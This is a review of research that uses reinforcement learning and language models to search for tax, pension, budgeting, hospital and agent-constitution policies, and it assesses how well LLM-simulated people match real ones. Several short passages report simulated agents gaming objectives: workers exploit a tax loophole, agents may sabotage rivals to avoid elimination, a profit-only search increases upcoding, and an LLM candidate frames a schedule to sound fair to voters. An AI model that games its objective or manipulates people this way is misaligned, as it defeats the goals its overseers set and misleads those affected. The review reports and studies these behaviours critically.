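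The results were at least repeatable. In the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues found that the median distance between learned tax schedules was 0.15 for runs with the same world and objective, and 0.57 for runs with different ones. So training doesn't produce very different outcomes at random. This doesn't rule out other equilibria, because every run used the same learning method and the same three stages, which may have led them all to the same one.

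The learned tax schedules look odd beside US federal rates, which rise with income, and the Saez rates in the 2020 version, which mostly fall. In the later four-worker experiments, the learned rates were highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The most skilled worker transferred 46% more to the others than under the rival schedules, and the least skilled earned 9% more from trading. Zheng and colleagues say that the environments are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the rates, so a taxpayer who asked why her hundredth coin is taxed more than her two-hundredth could be told only that the schedule worked in the simulation.

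### How the workers gamed the tax

High earners learned to pay less tax by varying their income from year to year. This works when the tax rate is highest in the middle bracket. In a simplified example, the tax is 20% on the first 40 coins, 60% on income between 40 and 160, and 20% on anything above. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 each year, or 160 in total. If she earns 40 in the first year and 280 in the second, she pays 8 and then 104, or 112 in total, which saves her 48 coins on the same two-year income.

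This wouldn't work if rates rose steadily with income, because the good year would push her into higher brackets. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under the US federal schedule, so the loophole comes from the shape of the learned tax. The designer still got the best scores because it had trained against workers who exploited the loophole, and presumably lost less from the gaming than it gained from the hump.

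The simulated workers couldn't evade tax by hiding income. They also couldn't emigrate, take payment in kind or lobby for a lower rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on workers having no responses beyond the actions the simulation allows. Training can prepare the designer for tricks that the workers discover, but not for those that the programmers left out.

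### From four workers to ten thousand households

Later systems more closely resemble the economies that governments deal with. In TaxAI, households save as well as work, and the government learns to set public spending and taxes on income, wealth and consumption. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes TaxAI and adds a basic income to it. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) continues the work on learned taxes with several groups.

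The broadest system is *EconGym*, a testbed by Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025). It has 11 types of participant, including households that age and retire, competing firms, commercial banks, a tax authority, a central bank and a pension authority. Users combine these to study more than 25 problems, from inheritance tax to monopoly pricing, with up to about 10,000 households. They can also choose how each participant makes decisions. A central bank, for example, might use reinforcement learning, follow an economist's formula, take instructions from a language model or replay historical interest rates.

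In one EconGym experiment, 1,000 households age over several decades while different designers run the pension system. A designer trained by reinforcement learning kept the fund solvent for 165 years, almost 100 years longer than a policy of always retiring people at 67. However, EconGym rewards a pension authority specifically for making the fund last. A language model kept the fund going for less time but gave each person higher utility. In separate runs with fixed retirement ages, retiring people later made the fund last longer but lowered their welfare.

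Mi and colleagues also compared 33 ways of running taxes, pensions and interest rates, again with 1,000 households. The table shows six. PPO and DDPG are two common reinforcement-learning methods. The Taylor rule uses inflation and output to set interest rates, and the IMF rule adjusts the retirement age. GDP and welfare appear to be totals over the whole run, so an economy that collapses early scores badly on both.

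| Taxes | Pensions | Interest rates | Years before the run ended | GDP (billions) | Welfare (millions) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | DDPG | DDPG | 2 | 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| PPO | PPO | PPO | 5 | 1.5 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Language model | Language model | Language model | 7 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Saez formula | DDPG | Language model | 78 | 30.6 | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| Historical policy | Historical policy | Historical policy | 78 | 24.1 | 1.22 | 0.39 |
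| Saez formula | IMF rule | Taylor rule | 84 | 18.4 | 1.26 | 0.47 |

When all three authorities used reinforcement learning, the economy usually collapsed within a few years. Mi and colleagues blame the size of the problem and the lack of economic knowledge to guide the search. The three designers probably also made learning harder for one another, since each one's best choice depends on what the other two are still learning to do. In a second table entry for three PPO designers, the economy lasted 54 years instead of 5, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Because two entries with the same label differ this much, small gaps elsewhere in the table mean little.

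The researchers conclude that combinations of learned designers and economic formulas consistently do best. That is true for GDP, which is highest in the fourth row of all 33. But the combination of three formulas in the last row lasted longest and tied for the highest welfare, and replaying historical policy also gave higher welfare than the fourth row. A town would therefore choose the fourth row if it voted for output and the last row if it voted for welfare. Some mixtures of designers and formulas did badly. For example, replacing the IMF rule in the last row with a DDPG designer cut GDP to 11.0 billion and welfare to 0.98 million.

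Unlike the AI Economist's workers, the households in these experiments are behaviour clones, trained on a 2022 survey of American households' finances, and their strategies stay fixed while the designer learns. This means that the households don't need retraining and the designer doesn't have to keep adjusting to changes in their strategies. But the Lucas critique applies again, because a clone can't adapt its strategy to a pension system unlike any that the people in the survey had faced.

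Retraining everyone would be slow at this scale. On the laptop that Mi and colleagues used for timing, one step of the model with ageing households took 2.7 milliseconds for 1,000 people and 62 milliseconds for 10,000. A billion steps, as in the AI Economist, would take about a month for the smaller population and about two years for the larger, excluding time for learning. Each step in EconGym covers a year, so a designer might need far fewer steps, but a second, inner level of learning households would still multiply the computing time.

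A successor, *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026), keeps the clones and fits the rest of the economy to national statistics. Language models try out candidate taxes in the simulation before choosing one. Simulated GDP was 10.29% higher than when the models chose without trial runs, or 8.89% higher in a version without a pandemic shock. Because the GDP is simulated, these gains can only show that trial runs help a designer do well in a simulation. The clones' consumption overlapped with the observed distribution by 94.9%, but changes in working hours were harder to predict. This weakness matters for setting taxes, because much of a tax's effect depends on how people change their hours.

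### If a vote set the objective

In all these systems, the researchers decide what the designer should maximise. Zheng and colleagues chose equality times productivity. EconGym assigns growth or equality to the tax authority, steady prices and growth to the central bank, and a solvent fund to the pension authority. If a vote reset the objective every round, as in Social Environment Design, the search would have to change in several ways.

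The most immediate problem is retraining when a vote changes the designer's objective. The workers in the AI Economist maximise their own utility whatever the designer's objective, so what they learned without taxes and under random ones would still be useful. However, the joint training of workers and designer, which accounts for about nine tenths of the steps, would have to start again. Training one designer on many objectives, with the result of the vote as an input, might require less computation. The designer would then have to learn good taxes for objectives that voters might never choose.

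The vote might also make little difference. Zheng and colleagues' two objectives led to similar learned tax schedules with four workers, but different ones with ten. Voters could find out beforehand how much their choice would change the taxes if the designer ran the search for every objective on the ballot and published the results, which would require a full training run for each.

Participants could exploit changes in the objective. For example, a skilled builder who expects next year's vote to favour total income could delay building until the tax falls. Workers trained under a single lasting objective would not have practised this, so the designer would not have learned to respond to it. Training would need to include sequences of votes, and if the simulated workers also cast those votes, they would have to learn how to vote as well as how to work.

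Gather-Trade-Build resets after ten tax years, clearing all houses and savings, whereas each voting round continues from the previous one. By the fourth round, some workers might be rich and houses might fill most of the good land. A designer trained only on runs that start with an empty map would then be setting taxes under conditions its training didn't cover.

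## Searching for policies with language models

A language model can take its objective as a sentence in its prompt (the input text), so it doesn't need retraining when a vote changes that objective. Its training text also covered taxes, fisheries and free riders, so it doesn't have to start its search from random rates.

### Proposing numbers from a record of past attempts

*Large Legislative Models* tested this idea in 2024 with two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The prompt contains a description of the economy and a list of every policy tried so far, with each policy's score and some facts about what happened. The model replies with the next policy as a few numbers, such as three tax rates. The simulated participants, who learn by reinforcement, start again from the same pretrained strategies and adapt to the new rates. The simulator scores the result,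 and a program adds it to the list. The model itself never changes, so everything it learns about the economy has to fit in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. In the town, the model would probably try a higher tax next if the list showed that a 50% tax did more for the poorest household than a 25% tax.

The researchers had reason to think that a few numbers would be enough. They replaced all the inputs to the AI Economist's neural network with ones and retrained it. Over three runs, it did as well as before. It still learned from its score, but it could no longer adjust the rates to what workers owned or traded. A fixed schedule was therefore good enough in Gather-Trade-Build, and training a large network was a roundabout way to find seven tax rates. MetaGrad, another learned designer, also did no worse when the researchers removed its network in a simpler game. They acknowledge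 that a real economy may need taxes that respond to events.

They compared the methods on three games. Harvest is similar to Zhang and colleagues' apple-picking game, and apples never grow back in a patch that players have picked clean. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, but a player loses 1 point for cleaning and gains only 0.1 for picking an apple. The designer sets one incentive for picking, one for cleaning and one for everything else. In Escape Room, two of the five players have to hold a lever so that the others can leave.

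| Designer | Harvest: steps needed | Harvest: final score | Clean Up: steps needed | Clean Up: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000 | 46.4 | 90,000 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000 | 44.4 | 89,000 | 39.2 |
| AI Economist | 984,000 | 44.7 | 2,465,000 | 43.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 587,000 | 44.0 | 2,003,000 | 38.2 |

Epsilon-greedy is a simple method that usually repeats the best policy it has found and occasionally tries one at random. It matched the AI Economist on Harvest in fewer steps and did about as well in Escape Room. The AI Economist was therefore not hard to beat on speed, but the language models were also more than ten times as fast as epsilon-greedy on both games in the table.

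The step counts cover only the games used to score policies, not the time participants spend adapting. Since participants got the same time to adapt to each policy under all four methods, the number of policies tried is a better measure of how much simulation each method needs. On Harvest, GPT-4o mini settled after about 12 policies, each scored over three games of 1,000 steps because the language models needed that many for a reliable score. The AI Economist used one game per policy and needed about 984 policies. Neither count includes the cost of running the language model, which was so high that the researchers cut its runs short.

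On Clean Up, the language models were fast but settled on lower payments for cleaning than the AI Economist did. Gemini typically stopped at about 2.0, while the AI Economist reached about 2.75. Gemini's written answers suggest that it tended to avoid extreme payments, especially for an action like cleaning that increases the harvest only indirectly. The researchers also found that language models often got stuck because they made small changes to earlier policies when they needed to try very different ones.

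Both models are now several generations old, and a stronger model might search more boldly. *LLM Economist* provides some evidence for this. After 5,000 steps, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 90.0% of the best welfare, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.8% and GPT-4o 98.2%. But language models also act as the workers in that simulation, and the workers' model apparently changed too, so part of the gain may come from workers who respond more sensibly to a tax.

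### A planner and a hundred workers

Language models can play the designer, the participants or both. *PolicySim* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses them only as participants. They imitate people on a social network, while a bandit algorithm more elaborate than epsilon-greedy adjusts what the network shows them.

The standard experiment in *LLM Economist* uses Llama 3.1 8B, running on a single graphics processor, for both the tax planner and the 100 workers. The researchers draw each worker's skill, which determines hourly income, from a curve fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. They also give each worker a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old technology entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, or a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. At every step, the model receives each worker's income, tax rate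 and recent results, and outputs that worker's weekly working hours, from 0 to 100.

The program's prompts give the workers a lot of help. One sample prompt includes the advice that the worker should work more than ten hours, because working less lowered its utility. A few lines of ordinary code could follow that advice. The biographies matter more in the "bounded" version of the experiment, where the model also judges whether a worker is satisfied with its taxes. A dissatisfied worker loses utility, and the researchers set the penalty so that one unsuitable tax bracket cuts utility by half.

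The planner receives the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax schedule so far. It can change the rates once per tax year, which lasts 128 steps. Shorter years give misleading scores because people haven't finished reacting to the new rates, as when the town's designer scores a 100% tax before anyone has reacted. The planner reached 62% of the best welfare with years of 8 steps, 85% with 64 and 90% with 128. Years of 256 steps brought no further improvement. Removing the prompt's instruction to return to schedules that had worked well had a similarly large effect, lowering the result from 85% to 63%.

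With seven tax brackets and bounded workers, the planner's schedule scored 93% above the actual US federal rates. A schedule labelled "Saez" scored 114% above the US rates, but it didn't come from Saez's formula. The researchers could not estimate a single elasticity for this case, so they tried variations on the planner's schedule and kept the best one. The planner had therefore missed a better tax close to its own, but this result doesn't show how the planner would compare with an economist who started from scratch.

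In a simpler case with three brackets and no satisfaction penalty, the researchers did use Saez's formula. They measured how workers responded to small changes in the planner's schedule and put those elasticities into the formula, which again produced a better tax than the planner's. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims an improvement over Saez solutions.

The 93% gain is in utility, which has no natural zero. Adding a constant to everyone's utility would change the percentage without changing which tax is better, so the figure isn't comparable to a 93% rise in income. Some of the gain may come from avoiding the dissatisfaction penalty, whose size the researchers chose.

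### What the simulated workers vote on

Only the simulated workers vote in *LLM Economist*'s yearly elections, and the majority decides who will set the taxes. Candidates, who can be workers themselves, publish their reasoning along with their tax schedules. One sample candidate proposes lower rates on middle incomes and an extra 2 percentage points on incomes above $1 million, explaining that this keeps "my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". If participants voted on objectives instead, as in Social Environment Design, they would not have to work out a candidate's real aims.

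The researchers describe one run in which two of three workers kept electing each other, and another in which 100 workers faced three tax brackets and the planner changed almost every year. Each new planner reset the taxes, so welfare jumped when the new schedule was good and drifted when it was poor.

The researchers conclude that elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax when people's preferences differ. This could be true, because a change of planner forces the search to try something new, which helps when the language model makes only small changes. But replacing the planner at random every year might have the same effect, and the two runs don't test that. The jumps in welfare are also hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that elections stabilise long-run outcomes.

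### Letting the model write the rule

A tax schedule is a list of numbers, but a policy written as code can also change those numbers when conditions change. For example, the town could add 10 percentage points to the tax whenever the poorest household has less than 25,000. To search for such rules, a program keeps a collection of them and scores each one. It shows a language model some of the better rules, asks for a modified version, scores that too and keeps the best. This is called evolutionary search, because successful rules survive and produce altered copies. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is a well-known example. Older evolutionary methods changed programs at random, whereas a language model can make purposeful changes that leave the program able to run.

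Rules are easiest to test when nobody's reaction to them needs to be simulated. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) searched for rules for elections in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. They collected ballots from 617 such elections in the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. GPT-4o mini wrote Python functions that give each project a priority, and a fixed program then funds projects in that order, skipping any that cost more than the money left. They used only elections with fewer than 1,000 voters in the search and tested the resulting rules on other elections, most of them larger.

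The score rewards welfare, measured for example by the total cost of the funded projects that each voter approved of, as a share of the highest total possible. It also penalizes unfairness. If a fifth of the voters all approve of the same projects, and those projects cost no more than a fifth of the budget, each of these voters should get at least as much from the result as those projects would have given them. Fairness is measured by how close the worst-served member of such a group comes to that amount, averaged over many groups. A rule loses a full point for each election in which its fairness falls below a threshold, which cancels any welfare it could have gained there.

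One of the rules the search found was:

priority = √(share of voters who approve) / (1 + cost / budget)

Suppose the budget is 100,000. A sports hall costs 90,000 and 64% of voters approve of it, so its priority is 0.8 / 1.9 = 0.42. A playground costs 20,000 and 36% approve of it, so its priority is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.50. The program funds the playground first, which leaves too little for the hall. The greedy rule that many cities use, which funds the most-approved projects first, would have funded the hall instead.

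In the large elections, the evolved rules reached 81.4% of the highest possible welfare, with a fairness of 0.901. Among the established proportional rules, which aim to give every group its share, the one with the highest welfare had slightly lower welfare, at 79.7%, but slightly higher fairness, at 0.927. The greedy rule reached 97.1% of the highest possible welfare, but its fairness was only 0.686. In the smaller test elections, the evolved rules did slightly better than the same proportional rule on both measures, with welfare of 80.2% against 78.0% and fairness of 0.940 against 0.938.

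The ballots came from elections held under other rules, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to the new rule. In the example, the hall's supporters could split the hall proposal into two projects of 45,000 each. Each half would then have a priority of 0.8 / 1.45 = 0.55, so the city would fund both and have too little left for the playground.

### Rules for hospitals that respond

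Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, simulate such reactions in a hospital. An administrator's rules set how strongly care teams are rewarded for profit and for quality, how many patients the hospital can treat, and how it distributes bonuses. The teams respond according to fixed formulas. They can exaggerate how ill a patient is to claim a higher payment (upcoding), turn difficult patients away, delay them, vary the effort they put into treatment, or change whom they treat first.

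Before searching for rules, the researchers changed one setting at a time. More audits reduced upcoding, but the teams picked more easy patients. The researchers call this pressure migration, because the incentive to make money remains and affects other behavior. A large bonus pool also backfired, moving the correlation between the teams' measured performance and patients' true health from −0.45 to −0.84. A search based only on billing or measured performance would have missed both problems.

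The main search had a mixed objective that rewarded the hospital's funds and reputation and penalised upcoding, rejections, long waits and insolvency. It began with nine rules written by the researchers and ran for 200 rounds. The table shows results on simulated patients that the search had not used.

| Rule | Upcoding rate | Rejection rate | Average wait | Hospital's funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
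| Profit-seeking rule | 0.758 | 0.068 | 1.78 | 7,288 |
| Best of the starting rules | 0 | 0.058 | 1.67 | 5,446 |
| Rule found by the search | 0 | 0.033 | 1.73 | 5,481 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the search eliminated upcoding and halved rejections compared with the profit-seeking rule, while keeping most of its funds. But the best starting rule had already eliminated upcoding, and the search improved on it mainly by reducing rejections, with slightly longer waits. When the researchers started with only a neutral rule, the search found nothing better. They therefore present the method as a way to refine good rules that people already have.

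The search could also change some of the formulas for how the care teams behave, including the one that determines how a patient's illness is reported, with its weights on extra payment, audit risk and ethics. In the rule it found for a separate objective based on welfare, a heavy weight on ethics keeps upcoding at zero. A hospital can change its bonus rules but can't dictate how much its staff mind cheating, so the results don't show what the administrator's rules could achieve alone.

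The objective mattered here as well. When the researchers rewarded profit and removed the penalties, the search raised the upcoding rate from 0.758 to 0.807, and the resulting code was just as readable.

### Rules in plain English

A rule can also be an instruction that participants read. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched for a "constitution", a short list of rules in order of priority, for six language-model agents on a 6-by-6 grid. The agents form two teams, gather wood, stone and gems, and contribute them to a building project. Every ten turns, the program eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so an agent can survive by working harder or by sabotaging another agent.

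The score is 0.5 times the share of projects completed, plus 0.3 times the share of agents alive at the end, minus 0.2 times the amount of conflict. Since four of the six agents are always eliminated over 40 turns, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6.

| Constitution | Score | Share of projects completed | Share of actions spent communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
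| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The winning constitution has seven rules. The first is to deposit needed resources immediately, and another allows a public message only when an agent has found at least two resources. Under the vaguer constitutions, agents spent most of their turns announcing where they were and offering to coordinate. Under the evolved one, agents could rely on each other to follow the same simple routine, so they had little to discuss.

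The comparison gives the search an advantage because only the search received a score for every constitution it tried. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, knew the objective, but in the prompt they print, they explain only the game, omit the scoring formula and say that there is no explicit winner. The constitution labelled "human-designed" consists of general principles, so nobody has shown how well a person could do after a few practice games.

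The agents also follow the constitution because their prompt tells them to. Its rules prescribe behaviour directly, unlike a tax. A government can't get people to work more just by telling them to, so the method suits organisations that run their own AI agents better than it suits a town setting a tax.

### Cost, readability and familiar answers

Language models need to try far fewer policies than reinforcement learning does. GPT-4o mini settled on a tax for Harvest after about a dozen attempts, the hospital search ran for 200 rounds, and the constitution search ran for 30. Trying fewer policies matters most when language models also simulate the participants, because those simulations are slow. With 1,000 workers, *LLM Economist* takes about 20 seconds per step on eight graphics processors, thousands of times as long as EconGym takes on a laptop. Even with 100 workers, it takes about four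 seconds per step, and at that speed the AI Economist's billion training steps would take more than a century.

Kumar and colleagues scored each constitution on only two games during the search, so luck affected the scores more. The winner scored 0.577 during the search but averaged 0.556 over ten games. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will usually overestimate its winner, so the winner should be tested again in new trials.

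Written rules have only a limited advantage in readability. A schedule of seven tax rates is already easy to read, and the results of removing the AI Economist's observations suggest that it didn't need its unreadable network, at least in that world. Code is more useful when a rule has to respond to events. For example, one of the hospital rules adds capacity when more than six patients are waiting, and a manager can check that line and object to it. But she can't tell from the code why the threshold is six or how the care teams will react.

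The model's explanations need checking too. GPT-4o mini described the budgeting rule with the square root as a geometric mean of approval and cost. A geometric mean is the square root of their product, but the code takes the square root of the approval share alone. This changes how much cost counts, so a city that published only the description would misinform its voters.

The models need so few trials mainly because of their background knowledge. *Large Legislative Models* tested removing the description of the game and asking the models only to find numbers with a high score, and both models did significantly worse on all three games. Some of that knowledge is useful economics, such as the idea that a tax can prevent overfishing. Some of it may be closer to recall, since other researchers had published Harvest and Clean Up before these experiments. One way to tell the two apart would be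 to change a game so that the usual remedy makes things worse, and see how quickly the model stops proposing it.

Background knowledge can also keep a search close to familiar policies. Claude's constitution instructed agents to communicate and share, which helps most teams but wasted turns in this game. In Mi and colleagues' simulated economy, language models whose goal was to raise GDP generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes when they could test policies first than when they could not. Their untested choices may have reflected typical tax systems or a poor estimate of how much people would work.

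More varied starting points help, but they don't guarantee a good result. Kumar and colleagues ran three searches with a single population of constitutions, and one got stuck at 0.255 with rules that encouraged too much communication. Two other searches, each with three populations that developed separately and exchanged their best rules, reached 0.530 and 0.577. When Wang and colleagues extended their hospital search to 300 rounds, the search improved on its best rule only three times, first in round 198.

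Another approach is to train the model on the consequences of its choices. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, argue that a policy can sound reasonable without making sense for the economy. They place a language model in six simulators built on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, systems of equations that central banks use to describe whole economies. The model chooses a policy and receives the next state of the economy and a reward, and reinforcement learning uses the reward to change the model itself. A policy's effects may take several quarters to appear, so the training method must also identify which earlier choice led to the reward. This training could correct habits the model learned from its training text, but it could also teach the model new ones that suit only the six simulators.

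## How the simulated people are built and how they differ from real ones

A designer ends up with the tax that works best on its simulated households, whatever search method it uses. That tax will work in the town only if real households respond in much the same way. The way the programmers built the simulated households affects how likely that is.

### Three ways to build a household

Suppose the designer raises the town's tax from 25% to 50%, and the program must determine how many hours a household will now work. A reward-maximising agent repeatedly tries different hours and keeps the number that gives it the most utility, according to a formula the programmers wrote. A behaviour clone estimates what the people in its records would have done. A language-model agent reads a description of the household and the new tax, then writes a number of hours.

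| Construction | What it needs | What it can respond to | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising agent | A utility formula, a list of possible actions and a lot of practice | Any rule it can practise under | It follows the formula more consistently than people would, and can't take an action that isn't on the list |
| Behaviour clone | Records of people's choices in the same kind of situation | Conditions like those in the records | Its predictions are unreliable in new conditions |
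| Language-model agent | A biography and a description of the situation | Anything a prompt can describe | Its answers can sound right for the person without matching what she would do |

For decades, transport planners have modelled travellers as simple reward-maximisers who choose between driving and public transport by comparing their utility. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, object that real travellers also act out of habit and social influence, and that models fitted to past data miss large changes in how people travel. They cite a 2003 study in which demand forecasts were off by more than 20% for about 85% of rail projects and half of road projects. Behaviour is only one possible reason for these errors, since such forecasts also depend on guesses about population and land use. But simulated maximisers can mislead a designer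 even in a simple game. The mechanism that Koster and colleagues trained on them lost the vote among real people because the rich player soon stopped contributing.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) built behaviour clones of rock-paper-scissors players from records of 411 people who made 129,087 choices against computer opponents. They used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, to write short programs that take the latest moves and points and return the probability of each possible next move. These programs predicted people's choices better than the standard models the researchers tried. But in every recorded game a win earned 3 points and a loss deducted 1, so the records don't show how people would play if a loss deducted 30.

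This is a serious problem for policy search, because the designer is looking for rules that nobody has lived under yet. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, make the same point about language models trained to imitate people.

Language-model agents seem to avoid the problem, since a prompt can describe any tax. Their biographies can be short or long. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, builds two sets of agents from the same Europeans. One set gets seven facts about each person, such as age, income and marital status, and the other gets about 175 of the person's survey answers. But even a long biography leaves much of an agent's behavior unspecified. Li and Tao point out that many different ways of making decisions can produce equally plausible text. If a simulated teacher says she supports the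 50% tax but will work a little less, that explanation is equally convincing whether she then cuts two hours or ten.

Researchers can combine the last two constructions by training a language model on recorded human answers. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), one such model, SOCRATES, matched the spread of people's answers in new studies 26% better than the model it started from. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on American opinion surveys. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance between its answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13. How well the training carried over to another topic depended on how closely the topics were related. As a side effect, a version that Jo trained on answers from a game show became worse at creative tasks.

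### How well agents match the people they copy

The best-known favourable result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers surveyed them again two weeks later and scored the model relative to how consistent each person was. If a person repeated 80% of her answers and the model matched 68% of all her answers, the model would score 85%. The average score was 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

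A later version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* compares agents built from several kinds of biography. Agents scored 74% with only demographic facts, 82% with survey answers, 83% with interviews, and 86% with both survey answers and interviews. A council that already has detailed survey answers would therefore gain only four percentage points by adding interviews. The richer biographies also narrowed the gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups, and the agents could predict some behaviour in economic games.

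Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They tested "digital twins", language-model agents that each imitate a particular person, based on that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other topics. In 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, the people and their twins answered the same questions. The accuracy score in the table is 1 if every twin gives exactly its person's answer. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict which people will answer higher or lower than others.

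| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy, and a correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. These results came from GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation in any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

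The two projects' results differ less than they seem to, because the projects measure different things. The interview study reported a high correlation across questions for each person. An agent can score well on that measure by giving the answers most people give, even with no information about the individual. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, so giving common answers doesn't help. They also note that the interview data are not public, which makes it hard to check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered.

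The twins' averages differed from the human ones, and accurate averages may be all a designer needs. On a typical outcome, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error to expect from surveying ten people.

Language models have done better at predicting the effects of experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many social-science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. This is encouraging for policy search, which depends on comparing rules. But Peng and colleagues cite evidence that language models exaggerate the size of effects, and the right tax rate depends on how large the effects are.

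In the town from the first section, each household earns half a percent less for every percentage point of tax. If the simulated households react in the right direction but twice as strongly, the designer predicts that the poorest household will do best under a 25% tax, with 22,500. The real household would get 26,250 under that tax, which is more than the council expected but less than the 31,250 it would get under the 75% tax.

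### Too little variation

In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than real people's. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to those of the real people. Peng and colleagues conclude that the language model's general idea of a person outweighs the details in the biography.

When simulated people vary less than real ones, how much this matters depends on the objective. Suppose five real people respond to a tax by working 10, 25, 40, 45 and 55 hours a week, while their simulated copies work 33, 34, 35, 36 and 37. Both groups average 35 hours, so if everyone earns the same hourly wage, a designer that maximises total income forecasts it correctly. A designer that maximises the income of the poorest predicts that the poorest person will earn 33 hours' pay, when the real one will earn 10 hours' pay.

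The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. If this carries over to work and taxes, the simulation will be least reliable for the households that an egalitarian objective is meant to help. Adding agents wouldn't solve this, because thousands of similar agents still leave out the person who works 10 hours.

Simulated patients show the same lack of variation. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), their answers to a survey about trust in the health-care system varied less than those of real people. On two of the questions, they also expressed less distrust, by about 1.4 standard deviations. A health ministry that tested a new rule on these patients could badly underestimate how many people would avoid it.

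### Politics, textbook knowledge and prompts

Some of the twins' errors had a political direction. They were more willing than the people they copied to pay taxes to improve health care for everyone, and more in favour of regulating fees and surcharges. They also trusted other people more and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. They matched political moderates better than they matched people with strong views, and their answers correlated less with people's answers on political questions than on others. A town that relied on them could therefore overestimate both support for a tax and willingness to let an AI system choose it.

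The twins also gave nearly perfect answers to factual questions that many people got wrong, including some about fees. This could distort the test of a complicated tax, because a simulated worker who understands every bracket will respond to rates that a real worker doesn't notice.

People often stick with whichever option a form has already selected, which is known as the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think descriptions of the classic experiment in the training data influenced the twins' answers. If so, reproducing famous experiments is weak evidence that an agent will behave like a person under a new tax.

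The wording of the prompt can also change the agents' answers. *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues, 2024) simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 coins and both get nothing if the other refuses. People most often offer 50, but their offers vary a lot. With plain instructions, nearly all the GPT-4 agents offered 50. When the prompt included examples of human offers, each with an explanation the researchers had written, the most common offer was usually 40. The model is old, but a designer still has to ask how much of a tax's apparent effect comes from the prompt.

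The choice of language model can matter even more. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a district of Pokhara, Nepal, where 100 agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. When the researchers replaced the model Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b and changed nothing else, the median agent's wealth fell by 22.9% and inequality rose by 5.8%. Removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect, though the researchers compared only six pairs of runs.

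### Playing the game differently from people

In the same simulation, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later, the agents still had 96.7% of the money. The researchers estimate that the agents spent only 3–4% of it, compared with a typical 20–50% for real households. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since studies of real households often follow the money for months. The low spending still matters for a tax that returns its revenue in equal shares, because if simulated households save nearly all of their share, the designer will miss most of the extra business for local shops.

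Little money reached workers through businesses either. In runs with 12 times as many tourist arrivals as the runs with few tourists, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but wages were almost the same. Owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their design partly explains why prices rarely changed, since owners had to choose to use a separate pricing tool and few ever did.

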